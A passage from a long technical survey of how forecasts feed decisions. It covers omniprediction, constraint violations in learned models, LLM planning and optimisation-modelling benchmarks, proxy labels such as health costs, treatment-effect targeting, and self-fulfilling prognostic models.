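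An omnipredictor has to do well on a whole family of losses, compared with a chosen set of rival rules called the comparison class. Let f(x) be the forecast for a case x. It is an omnipredictor if, for every loss ℓ in the family, there is a function k such that

average of ℓ(y, k(f(x))) ≤ lowest average of ℓ(y, c(x)) for any rule c in the class + δ

where y is the outcome (1 or 0) and δ is a small allowance for error. The rival rule c can be different for each loss, while f stays the same. The function k is the post-processing step, which turns a forecast p into the action t that minimises

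p × ℓ(1, t) + (1 − p) × ℓ(0, t)

For the doctor, k is just the cost threshold. Applying it takes no data and no retraining.

The true probabilities meet this definition for every loss and every comparison class, but nobody can learn them in general. The 2021 paper proves that a weaker condition, multicalibration, is enough to meet it for all convex losses with bounded slope. Researchers in algorithmic fairness had introduced multicalibration to make forecasts calibrated within many overlapping groups of people. The version used here requires every rule in the comparison class to be almost uncorrelated with the outcome among cases with the same forecast.

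The proof takes all the cases with one forecast p and compares a rival rule c with the omnipredictor:

1. Replace c's actions by two averages, one over the cases where the event happened and one over the rest. Because the loss is convex, this can't raise the average loss.
2. Since c is almost uncorrelated with the outcome, the two averages are nearly equal. So c does hardly better than a single fixed action.
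3. The best fixed action for these cases is k(p), which is the action the omnipredictor already leads to.

If the remaining covariance between rule and outcome averages at most α, and the slope of the loss never exceeds B, the omnipredictor's loss is at most 2αB above that of the best competing rule.

The forecast of 2% for all 1,000 patients fails this condition if the comparison class contains a rule that picks out the higher-risk half, because that rule correlates with illness. An algorithm can build a multicalibrated forecast by searching for such correlations and splitting the cases wherever it finds one.

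### Sample costs and many tasks

The first omniprediction methods needed impractical amounts of data. To come within ε of the best rule for a single loss, an analyst needs a number of records that grows like 1/ε². *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, 2025) reports that a 2023 omniprediction method needed a number that grew like 1/ε¹⁰. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constant factors, that is 10²⁰ records instead of 10,000.

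Their own method brings the growth in data back to about 1/ε² for a family of losses that includes all bounded convex losses and many others. It replaces full calibration with a condition that is easier to meet: the model has to be right on average over all cases with forecasts below any given threshold, rather than at each forecast value. Serving all these losses then takes little more data than serving one.

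People who use a hospital's predictions also care about different patients. *Panprediction* (Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2025) describes an intensive-care doctor, a discharge planner and an actuary, who use different losses and look at different, overlapping groups. A panpredictor has to match the best rival rule, within a permitted error, for every combination of loss and group. The number of records it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. The permitted error is larger for smaller groups, and for a group containing 1% of patients it is ten times as large as for the whole population.

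Both methods reached the 1/ε² rate only with partly random forecasts, so two identical patients could get different probabilities. For fixed forecasts, Balakrishnan and colleagues needed about 1/ε³ records. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, achieved the 1/ε² rate with fixed forecasts for both omniprediction and panprediction. Drawing one random forecast for each kind of patient and keeping it can break the guarantee when that kind appears often. Their method therefore estimates a range for each kind of patient and narrows it as more records come in, so forecasts for common kinds have little room to vary randomly.

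Most of these results concern yes-or-no outcomes. *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (2026) extends omniprediction to more than two classes, where several mathematical shortcuts no longer work. These theorems are about what an algorithm can achieve with enough data, and they don't establish that an ordinary trained network, such as the one for X-rays, is an omnipredictor.

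### Limits of the guarantee

An omnipredictor is only guaranteed to do about as well as the best rule in its comparison class. If the class contains only rules that treat every patient alike, the forecast of 2% for everyone qualifies, even though the doctor's loss is 980 instead of 580. A richer class gives a stronger guarantee but usually takes more data. Balakrishnan and colleagues also require the analyst to choose the losses, groups and rival rules before training. Their family of losses is very broad, so the choice of groups and rules is likely to matter more.

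*Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a forecast can meet the definition of an omnipredictor and still be wrong on average. Suppose half of all patients are ill, but in a pattern so complex that no rule in the comparison class correlates with it. A forecast of 50% for everyone is then an omnipredictor, because no rule in the class can do noticeably better. Raising the forecast to 100% for exactly the patients who are ill makes their forecasts correct and leaves the rest unchanged, so the result is still an omnipredictor. But the average forecast is now 75%, while only 50% of patients are ill. A hospital that added up these forecasts to plan its beds would prepare for 50% more patients than it needed to.

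This would not make the doctor's treatment decisions any worse, but she would lose the "no surprises" guarantee. Casacuberta and colleagues also study a stricter condition, under which the forecasts must correctly predict how much better or worse each rival rule would do. They prove that this condition does require a form of calibration for common losses.

Finally, someone still has to judge how bad each kind of error is when the decision is made. Autor and colleagues chose the ratio of 99 to 1 themselves, and a doctor who treats whenever illness is more likely than not is implicitly counting a missed illness and an unnecessary treatment as equally bad.

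## Why fitted models break constraints

In the methods so far, a model makes a forecast, and an optimiser or a cost threshold turns it into a decision. A model trained on people's past decisions can also output the decision itself. That decision may break a constraint, even if every decision in the training data was feasible, meaning that it met every constraint.

### The average of two allowed routes

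Suppose half the recorded drivers pass 1 km to the left of a lake's centre and half pass 1 km to the right. A model trained on squared error predicts the mean, which is the middle of the lake. Its average loss is 1, while always going left would have an average loss of 2. Absolute error doesn't favour the real routes either, because every point between them has the same loss. A model trained on log loss can put half its probability on each side, but if it draws a new direction at every step, it may set off to the left and then turn right into the lake.

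*Manipulate by Seeing* (2023) describes a robot that has to push a block past an obstacle. The researchers recorded 100 demonstrations, half going left and half going right. A policy trained to imitate them by minimizing squared error pushed the block straight into the obstacle.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid the averaging in *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes* by splitting the decision in two. Their program computes the gaps between nearby obstacles, one network picks a gap, and a second network outputs the next step towards it. In simulation, their method succeeded in 95.2% of tests on new maps, compared with at most 20% for four methods that learned from the same kind of demonstrations without the computed gaps. Averaging may not explain the whole difference, since the first network also receives its previous choice, which helps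 it stick to one side. A rule that always took the gap nearest the goal succeeded in 66.7% of the tests.

The average of allowed plans is always allowed when the allowed set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The clinic's five-sided region of plans is convex, but the land around a lake isn't. A set of whole-number plans isn't convex either, because the average of one van and two vans is 1.5 vans.

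Even when the feasible set is convex, a fitted model's output often falls outside it, because the best plans tend to lie on the edge, so a small error can break a constraint. The clinic's best plan, 8 A patients and 8 B patients, uses all 40 available nurse-hours. A model that outputs 8.3 and 8 has a tiny squared error, but its plan needs 40.3 nurse-hours.

### Penalties and limits

A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the objective whenever a plan breaks a limit. Suppose the clinic replaces its 40-hour limit with a penalty of 0.1 life-years for each hour above 40. Treatment A has 20 unused places, each of which adds 0.2 life-years and takes one hour. The optimiser fills them all. The plan now takes 60 hours, and the objective still rises by 2 life-years, a gain of 4 minus a penalty of 2.

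An optimiser will break a constraint that has a finite penalty whenever the gain is larger than the penalty. A penalty of 0.3 would keep the plan at 40 hours only while an extra hour is worth less than 0.3 life-years. If four more places opened on treatment B, an extra hour would be worth 0.5 life-years, so the optimiser would give 12 patients treatment B and exceed the limit by 8 hours.

The clinic can also put a price λ on every hour, and maximise

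life-years − λ × (hours − 40)

with no limit on hours. The result depends on λ:

| Price per hour | Best plan | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 28 A and 8 B | 60 |
| Exactly 0.2 | 8 B and any number of A | 32 to 60 |
| Between 0.2 and 0.5 | 8 B | 32 |

With a penalty of 0.2 per hour, the best score is 17.6, the same as for the best plan under the 40-hour limit. This penalty is the Lagrange multiplier of the limit, and in a linear program it equals the dual value from the section on decision-focused training. But the penalty alone doesn't make stopping at 8 A patients the only best plan, because the plans in the middle row are tied. If each extra patient gained slightly less than the one before, the right penalty would give a single best plan.

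In non-convex problems, there may be no penalty weight that leads to the best solution within the constraint. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give an example in which x lies between 0 and π/2 and the task is to minimise cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit. With a limit of 0.5, the best allowed choice is x = π/6. Suppose the limit is replaced by a penalty, so that the task is to minimise cos x plus a fixed weight times sin x. Any weight below 1 leads to x = π/2, where sin x is twice the limit. Any weight above 1 leads to x = 0, which satisfies the limit but makes cos x as large as possible. No weight leads to π/6. Training a neural network is rarely a convex problem, so the same thing can happen there.

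Ramirez and colleagues recommend stating the limit and letting the price adjust during training:

new λ = max(0, old λ + step size × (amount used − limit))

A constrained method raises the penalty weight while the model is over the limit and lowers it when the model is under. In one example, a network had to have at least half its parameters equal to zero. Finding a suitable fixed penalty weight took seven full training runs, whereas a constrained method can meet the requirement in one. The adjustable weight also solved the cosine problem, but only when its updates were strongly damped. Penalties do suit soft preferences, and a limit met on the training data may still fail on new data.

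### Uncertain limits

The clinic may not know how many nurse-hours it will have. If the number is equally likely to be anywhere from 30 to 50, the average is 40, but a plan that needs 40 hours will run short half the time. Liu warns that a plan feasible for the average limit can be infeasible in many actual cases.

Planners have several ways to deal with this. They can list possible values of the limit, called scenarios, and require the plan to work in all of them. They can use a chance constraint, which requires the plan to work with at least a chosen probability. Or they can plan for a second stage, in which the clinic sees the shortfall and corrects it. Suppose it can hire agency nurses at a cost it values at 0.4 life-years per hour:

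| Rule | Plan | Expected life-years | Chance of running short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the mean | 8 A and 8 B | 17.6 if the nurses turn up | 50% |
| Chance constraint, 90% | 8 B | 16.0 if the nurses turn up | 10% |
| Work in every case | 2 A and 7 B | 14.4 | 0 |
| Second-stage correction | 8 A and 8 B | 16.6 after agency costs | 0 |

The chance constraint limits the plan to 32 hours, the 0.1-quantile of the hours available. With agency nurses, the 40-hour plan falls short by an average of 2.5 hours, a loss of 1 life-year. If agency nurses cost more, the clinic should book fewer patients.

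All of these rules except the first need more than a forecast of the mean.

### Adding constraints to learned systems

*Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025) points out that adding a penalty to the training loss guarantees nothing about any particular output. Other methods give stronger guarantees.

One fix is to project the output onto the allowed set, which means replacing it with the nearest feasible point. If a network outputs a plan for 10 A patients and 9 B patients, the plan takes 46 hours. The nearest feasible plan has about 9.65 A and 7.59 B patients, takes exactly 40 hours and gains 17.1 life-years, while the best plan gains 17.6. The clinic would also have to round to whole patients. For the driver in the lake, the nearest feasible point is on the shore, but points on both sides may be equally near.

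Researchers can also build the limit into the network, so that training takes it into account. Sometimes a formula is enough. For example, a network that splits a budget can output positive scores and divide each by their total, so the shares always add up to 100%. *HardNet* (2024) describes a more general method that makes projection the network's last layer. In tests on an optimisation problem with linear constraints, its answers always met the constraints. They were slightly worse than a conventional solver's but much quicker to compute.

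The guarantee depends on the shape of the constraints. HardNet's guarantee for linear constraints requires that some feasible output exists, that no constraint duplicates another and that there are no more constraints than outputs. *CAffNet* (2026) removes the last two conditions. *Pinet* (2025) covers many convex sets. *HardNet++* (2026) proves only that, under certain assumptions, repeated corrections approach the allowed set for general curved constraints. *FSNet* (2025) adds the size of the correction to the training loss, which encourages outputs that need little correction.

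Predict-then-optimise gives a stronger guarantee because it passes forecasts to a solver. For a linear program, the solver returns a plan that is feasible and optimal for the numbers it receives, or reports that no feasible plan exists. The plan can still fail if the forecast of nurse-hours is wrong.

Constrained reinforcement learning handles sequences of decisions. It searches for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that keep some expected quantity, such as nurse-hours used, within a limit, often by using an adjustable penalty like the one above. The limit usually applies to an average. A policy that uses 38 nurse-hours on nine days and 58 on the tenth meets an average limit of 40, even though it far exceeds 40 on the tenth day. The policy may also break the limit during training.

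### Language models as planners

Travel planning has become a standard test of whether language models can stay within stated limits. *TravelPlanner*, a 2024 benchmark, contains 1,225 trip requests and a database of nearly four million records. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) describes the scoring, which uses eight commonsense constraints, such as not repeating restaurants, and five hard ones, such as the budget. A plan passes only if it meets every constraint that applies. GPT-4 passed on 0.6% of requests.

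Scores have risen a lot since then. *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (2026) reports a pass rate of 94.4% when its system receives the relevant travel information and 91.7% when the system has to find it. In the same study, asking a language model directly for a plan gave a pass rate of 0.56%. The system plans transport, accommodation, meals and attractions separately while tracking a shared budget. Because the system used older models such as DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-3.5, most of the improvement probably came from the program around the model.

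*State-Centric Decision Process* (Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues, 2026) found that methods that write the whole plan at once exceeded the budget on 20–30% of feasible tasks. Its own method, which checks each constraint before moving on, reached 65.6% with GPT-4o. Part of this gain came from ordinary software that removed options that broke a constraint before the model chose.

A model can identify every constraint and still break some of them. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) tested two models on 50 TravelPlanner requests. The small Qwen3-4B identified every required constraint in 84% of cases, but only 16% of its plans passed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash identified them all in 86% of cases, and 90% of its plans passed.

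A plan must meet all of its constraints, not just most of them. If a plan has ten constraints and a model has a 95% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it meets all ten only about 60% of the time. In *PlanningBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 passed 92% of the individual checks on average but passed every check on only 63% of tasks.

Newer benchmarks are harder. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 533 solvable travel tasks. GPT-5.6 did best, producing a fully feasible plan for 46.2% of them, while the median model did so for 6.6%. GPT-5.6 usually met the stated limits. Its main weakness was needs the request only implied, such as the facilities a family with children would want. It met these needs on 46.3% of the tasks that had them. Such needs are like the limit on bouillon cubes that Dantzig never thought to write down. However, the researchers fixed the list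 of facilities for each kind of traveller, so a plan that a real family would like could still fail.

### Language models that write the optimisation problem

Powell now recommends using a language model to turn a verbal request into an objective and constraints for a solver, rather than to choose the plan itself. *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (2024) did this for TravelPlanner. GPT-4 translated each request into code, and a solver searched for a plan that satisfied it. The solver enforces whatever constraints the language model writes, even if they misstate the request.

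*SemOPT* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error in such systems. With a syntactic error, the code fails to run or the solver finds no feasible plan, so the user knows something is wrong. With a semantic error, the code runs but solves the wrong problem. *Optimization and Constraint Modeling using LLMs with a Retrieval Augmented Generation Process* (2026) lists common mistakes, including ignored constraints, invented variables, and minimising where the user wanted to maximise.

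Suppose a language model leaves out the clinic's limit of 8 places on treatment B. The solver returns a plan that treats 10 B patients and gains 20 life-years, and labels it optimal. With the limit included, the best possible gain is 17.6 life-years. Removing a constraint cannot make the optimum worse, so this kind of error tends to make the result look better. If the model instead writes the objective as "maximise patients", the solver returns the 31-patient plan, which is feasible but gains only 11.6 life-years.

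*FrontierOR* (2026) tested 12 language models on 180 problems from operations research papers, many of them very large. Each model read a description in plain prose and wrote a program to solve the problem. The reference programs, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote and experts checked, used Gurobi, a leading commercial solver. These are the results for the best model and two others:

| Model | Program runs | Feasible answer | Feasible and within 1% of reference |
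|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 99% | 69% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99% | 58% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 93% | 34% | 29% |

The first column gives the share of problems on which the program ran on a tiny example, and the other columns give shares of the large test cases. Programs that ran out of time count as infeasible, so the feasibility figures reflect timeouts as well as misunderstandings. But typical errors included leaving out a constraint, such as a capacity limit. Mistakes in specifying constraints made up 39% of the errors for Claude Opus 4.6. For Claude Fable 5, ordinary programming mistakes were the largest group of errors.

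Even a correct formulation can be impractically slow to solve. *Right Answers, Costly Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared programs written by 11 language models with expert-reviewed reference versions. For every model, most of the programs that found the correct optimum took longer to solve than the reference version. In one problem, where production blocks shared a labour budget, GPT-5.5's version took about 236 times as long. The reference version used a single price for labour, much like the clinic's λ, instead of a separate variable for every way of running each block.

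Feedback helps a great deal with feasibility. On FrontierOR's 50 hardest problems, the best system for revising programs raised the share of feasible answers from 65% to 96% on test cases it had not used for the revisions. It could try 20 programs per problem and see which constraints each one broke, as well as the gap between its answer and the reference solution. Both kinds of feedback came from a correct, expert-checked version of the problem. Someone with a new problem usually has no such version, and a check on feasibility alone would not catch a wrong objective.

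## When the model predicts the wrong quantity

More data and a more flexible model bring a forecast closer to the quantity recorded in the training data, usually called the label. If the decision depends on a different quantity, even a perfect forecast of the label can lead to the wrong choice.

### Health costs in place of health needs

Many US health systems offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex illnesses. This extra care is expensive, so health systems use commercial software to score patients by risk. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year.

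Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used tools at a large academic hospital. They had the tool's scores, the data used to calculate them, and the later costs and health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

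The software predicts what a patient will cost in the coming year, without using race as an input. Judged by cost, it treated Black and White patients almost equally. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But among patients with scores at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

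The two results are consistent because health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to poorer patients' difficulty in reaching care, discrimination, and distrust. Ranking patients by even an exact forecast of cost would therefore tend to place Black patients below equally sick White patients.

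To measure the gap, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the cutoff rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No hospital could have made these swaps in advance, because they depend on how sick patients turned out to be.

A separate test shows what a working model could do. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of held-out patients to whom each model gave the highest scores:

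| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. Doctors' review raised that share much less. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been picked at random.

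The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. A new label that combined health with cost cut that excess by 84%, to 7,758. This was a test on past records, so it doesn't show how much any patient's health would improve.

Cost was a defensible label because insurers record it thoroughly, sicker people cost more on average, and the programme was partly meant to save money. The number of conditions is also a proxy, since it counts a mild condition the same as a severe one. Whichever label it picks, a health system that gives places to the highest scorers assumes that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most.

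### Who is at risk and who can be helped

Suppose a clinic has two places in a programme that tries to keep people out of hospital, and knows these probabilities exactly:

| Patient | Chance of admission without the programme | Chance with it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 85% | 5 points |
| Ben | 70% | 65% | 5 points |
| Carla | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| Dev | 20% | 5% | 15 points |

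If the clinic picks the two patients at highest risk, Ana and Ben, it prevents 0.1 admissions on average, compared with 0.45 if it picks Carla and Dev. Picking two patients at random would prevent 0.275, so picking by risk does worse than chance here, even when the risk forecast is perfect.

Y(0) is a patient's outcome without the programme, and Y(1) is the outcome with it. A risk model estimates the average of Y(0) for patients with characteristics x. The clinic needs the average of Y(0) − Y(1), which is the treatment effect. Ranking by risk gives the right order if the programme cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion, because the people at highest risk then gain the most.

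Treatment effects are harder to estimate than risk because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the programme. The usual solution is to assign places at random and compare similar patients in the two groups. If the groups are the same size and their outcomes vary equally, estimating the difference between their averages takes four times as many patients in total as estimating a single average with the same precision. Historical records are also much easier to get than experimental data, which helps explain why so many organisations settle for predicting risk.

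Companies do the same when they send special offers to the customers most likely to leave. *Retention Futility* (Ascarza, 2018) reports two field experiments that tested this practice. A North American membership organisation added a gift to its renewal message for some members, and a Middle Eastern mobile phone company texted some customers an offer of extra credit. Because the companies randomised the offers, Ascarza could model who responded to them and compare targeting by response with targeting by risk. According to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O’Dell Award* (2023), targeting by response reduced the share of customers who left by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points. In some cases, targeting the customers at highest risk made more of them leave.

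An offer can backfire if it reminds people that they could go elsewhere. *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* describes an earlier experiment in which a company encouraged customers to switch to the plan that would cost them least. Within three months, 10% of these customers had left, compared with 6% of the control group.

Targeting by risk sometimes works. *Target the Ego or Target the Group* reports a trial in which a telecommunications company listed some likely leavers for a phone call, which cut departures by 1.9 percentage points from 17.2%. But the trial included only likely leavers, so it can't show whether calling other customers would have worked better. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* goes further than Ascarza by training the model on the profit each offer is expected to add, much as decision-focused learning trains a forecast on the cost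 of the resulting plan.

With aid to the poor, there is a further complication, because a planner may have good reason to care about both need and effect. If a household would consume y without help and aid adds Δ, the planner's gain from helping it is

W(y + Δ) − W(y)

where W rises more slowly as y grows, so that an extra dollar counts for more in a poorer household. How quickly W flattens out is a value judgement.

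*Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2022) studied this trade-off in rural Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly had given about $1,000 to every household with a thatched roof in randomly selected villages. The researchers used 16 facts about each of 4,749 households, such as its size and main assets, to predict how poor the household would be without the money and how much the money would change its finances. They compared the half predicted to be poorer with the half predicted to gain most, two groups that can overlap. Consumption per person was 45% lower in the poorer half, but the increase in household consumption from the money was 64% larger in the half with the largest predicted gains.

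For every shape of W that the researchers tried, across a conventional range, the best plan included at least as many of the households that would gain most as of the poorest ones. In the published version of the paper, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) make an exception for planners with extremely redistributive preferences. In the 2022 version, they also found that poorer households gained more on an index of food security. That may be because the index reflects food per person, and every household received the same sum regardless of its size.

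The prediction method also mattered. Households chosen using ordinary linear regression gained far less than predicted. A planner with too little experimental data might therefore do better to target need, which is easier to predict.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A risk model's predictions also reflect the treatment that past patients received. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that rated hospital patients with asthma as less likely to be readmitted. Doctors had been sending these patients to intensive care, where better treatment lowered their risk. A hospital that used the model to withhold intensive care would remove the treatment that had made the prediction accurate.

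In other cases the decision makes the forecast look better. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) give the example of a cancer centre that offers radiotherapy to all its dying patients. To reduce overtreatment, the centre decides to reserve it for those with the best chance of living another six months. A model forecasts survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond best to it.

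Suppose 70% of patients with slow tumours survive six months with or without radiotherapy, while radiotherapy raises six-month survival for patients with fast tumours from 25% to 40%. The new rule withholds radiotherapy from patients with fast tumours, so 15 more of every 100 die within six months. It continues to treat patients with slow tumours, who get no benefit.

Medical researchers often judge such models by the AUC, which is the probability that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. In this example the AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.73 because the rule widened the gap between the two groups. Anyone who monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model was working better than before.

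The reverse can happen with a helpful model. If doctors start giving heart medicine to the patients at highest risk, those patients have fewer heart attacks, the two groups become more alike and the AUC falls. For a simple case, van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC implies:

| Patients treated under the new rule | Treated before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
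| Those with good forecasts | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Those with good forecasts | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Those with bad forecasts | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Those with bad forecasts | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |

Checking calibration would reveal a change at the cancer centre, because the model still forecasts 40% survival for a group in which only 25% now survive. But a heart model that helped patients would also become miscalibrated, because its high-risk patients would do better than forecast. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can stay calibrated after it is introduced only if it doesn't change treatment in ways that affect outcomes.

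The earlier result that a doctor can rely on calibrated forecasts of pneumonia still holds, because treatment affects whether a patient survives but not whether she had pneumonia when she arrived.

The proofs assume that doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, and that the model sorts patients by a single yes-or-no feature. The evidence is mathematical and simulated, so it gives little indication of how often hospitals use harmful models of this kind. But the practice at issue does exist, since doctors use prognostic scores for small-cell lung cancer partly to avoid aggressive treatment of patients with poor prospects.

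Retraining on new records can entrench the mistake. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a hospital that uses a model to rule out ECMO, a treatment that oxygenates blood outside the body, for patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. If ECMO later improved enough to save some of these patients, the hospital's records wouldn't show the improvement, because none of them would have received the treatment. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, though this leaves less data to learn from.

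Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. They also advise researchers to predict the outcome under each possible treatment. Such predictions require either a large trial or records of everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

### The case against predictive optimization

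Wang and colleagues argue that problems like these affect a whole class of systems. They use "predictive optimization" for any system in which machine learning predicts a person's future and an organisation uses the prediction to decide something about them. Software that scores defendants by their risk of re-arrest is one example. The definition excludes programs that apply fixed rules for welfare benefits and models that copy the marks human examiners gave to essays.

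They searched 387 news reports, papers, web pages and other sources and found 47 possible examples. From these they chose eight with serious consequences for people, including COMPAS, which US courts use to assess defendants, and the health software that Obermeyer and colleagues had studied. They checked each against seven objections:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A student may be likely to drop out because she is moving to another city, and extra tutoring won't keep her.
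- The label often differs from what the decision-maker cares about. Courts want to know about crime, but their records show arrests, which also depend on where the police look.
- The training data may come from a different population. In some places that use one US pre-trial tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the tool's training data.
- People's futures are hard to predict. A simple model with two inputs did almost as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137.
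- Error rates differ between groups. If reoffending is more common in one group than in another, a calibrated model can't in general have equal false-alarm rates for both.
- People need a way to challenge mistakes, and providing one uses up much of the money that automation was supposed to save.
- People change their behaviour to improve their scores, which makes the scores less informative.

Wang and colleagues found evidence for all seven objections in all eight cases. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default, and that developers should have to show how a system avoids these problems before anyone uses it. At present, critics usually have to prove harm after a system is in use.

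The evidence is only partial for 34 of the 56 combinations of system and objection, meaning that it comes from a similar system or from the researchers' own analysis. The researchers attribute much of this to companies' secrecy. They also selected the eight cases for their importance, so we can't infer from them how common the problems are among less consequential systems. These limits weaken the claim that the flaws are universal more than they weaken the argument for shifting the burden of proof, since secrecy is itself a reason to ask developers for evidence.

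Several of the objections apply to human decision-makers too. Judges also work with arrest records, and the doctors in Obermeyer's study corrected little of the software's bias. Wang and colleagues accept that legitimacy depends partly on the alternatives. Their suggestions include a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard and broad public categories, such as those the United States used when COVID-19 vaccines were scarce. Priority by age reflected the risk of death, while priority for health workers also recognised the risks they had taken for others. People could understand these rules and argue about them, which would have been much harder with an individual risk score.

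### When a prediction is enough

The best-known defence of prediction in public policy came earlier. In *Prediction Policy Problems* (2015), Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Obermeyer compare two responses to a drought or a cloudy sky. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know only whether it will rain. Someone deciding whether to pay for a rain dance needs to know whether dancing causes rain. If x is the action, y the outcome and π the payoff, the effect of a small change in the action is

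dπ/dx = ∂π/∂x + (∂π/∂y) × (dy/dx)

The term ∂π/∂x is the direct benefit of the action, such as staying dry. Its size depends on y, so the decision-maker has to predict y. The term dy/dx is the effect of the action on the outcome. For an umbrella it is zero, so a prediction is enough.

The newspaper seller described earlier has an umbrella problem, because the number of papers she orders doesn't change how many people want one. A grid operator who schedules generation to meet demand has the same kind of problem. Decisions about people are rarely umbrella problems, and Wang and colleagues write that they found no case in which causal modelling was unnecessary.

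Wang and colleagues examine the main example in Kleinberg and colleagues' 2015 paper, hip and knee replacements for older Americans. Recovery is long and painful, so the operation does little for a patient who dies within the year. Kleinberg and colleagues predicted deaths between 1 and 12 months after surgery. They estimated that reassigning operations from the riskiest 10% of patients to lower-risk patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations but also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived. Wang and colleagues object that the model would therefore be wrong about nearly four in five of the patients turned away.

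That figure leaves out the patients who would get surgery instead. The number of operations stays the same, but fewer go to people about to die. The more serious objection is that patients with the same risk of death may benefit from surgery by very different amounts. Predicting death identifies many people whom surgery can't help for long, but it doesn't rank the rest by how much they would gain.

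Bail decisions are closer to the umbrella example. A defendant in jail can't skip a court date, so jailing someone reduces the expected number of missed hearings by exactly that person's risk of missing one. Similarly, if the programme in the clinic's table cut every patient's chance of admission to zero, its effect on each patient would equal that patient's risk.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) studies such decisions in New York City. Its data show how defendants behaved only if a judge had released them. Cases reach judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The paper therefore starts with the people whom lenient judges released and uses a model to choose which of them to jail as well, until the jailing rate matches that of a stricter judge. The model's choices can then be compared with the stricter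 judge's, using only people whose behaviour is on record. One simulation in the paper suggests that ranking defendants by predicted risk could reduce crime, measured mainly by missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

A model that predicts only missed court dates leaves out other outcomes a judge may care about, such as violence or racial disparities. If judges jail fewer of the people with high predicted risk because of these other goals, the model's apparent advantage is misleading. The researchers call this omitted-payoff bias, and they checked for it by measuring the other goals directly. Their simulated rule also reduced every category of crime they examined, including violent crime, and they could reduce racial disparities in jailing while still achieving gains.

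This check works only for goals that appear in the records, which may not include a judge's concern for a defendant's children. The study also compares only ways of choosing whom to jail, not other ways of getting people to court. Wang and colleagues cite research in which simple reminders reduced missed court dates. A defendant who forgets dates and one who plans to flee may have the same risk score, but a reminder will probably help only the first.

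## What is lost when a proxy is maximised

Organisations optimise proxies such as health costs, arrest records and risk scores in place of what they want. Theorists have studied what happens to the true objective as this optimisation gets stronger. They predict outcomes ranging from mild disappointment to disaster, depending mostly on what they assume about the proxy's errors.

### The optimiser's curse

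The mildest problem arises even when every estimate is unbiased, meaning its errors average to zero. Suppose ten treatments would each add exactly 2 life-years per patient. A clinic estimates each one separately, with errors that follow a bell curve and have a standard deviation of 0.5 life-years, then picks the treatment with the highest estimate. That estimate is almost always too high, because all ten errors are negative only once in 1,024 times. The largest of the ten errors averages 1.54 standard deviations, or 0.77 life-years, so on average the clinic will expect about 2.77 life-years per patient from a treatment that adds 2.

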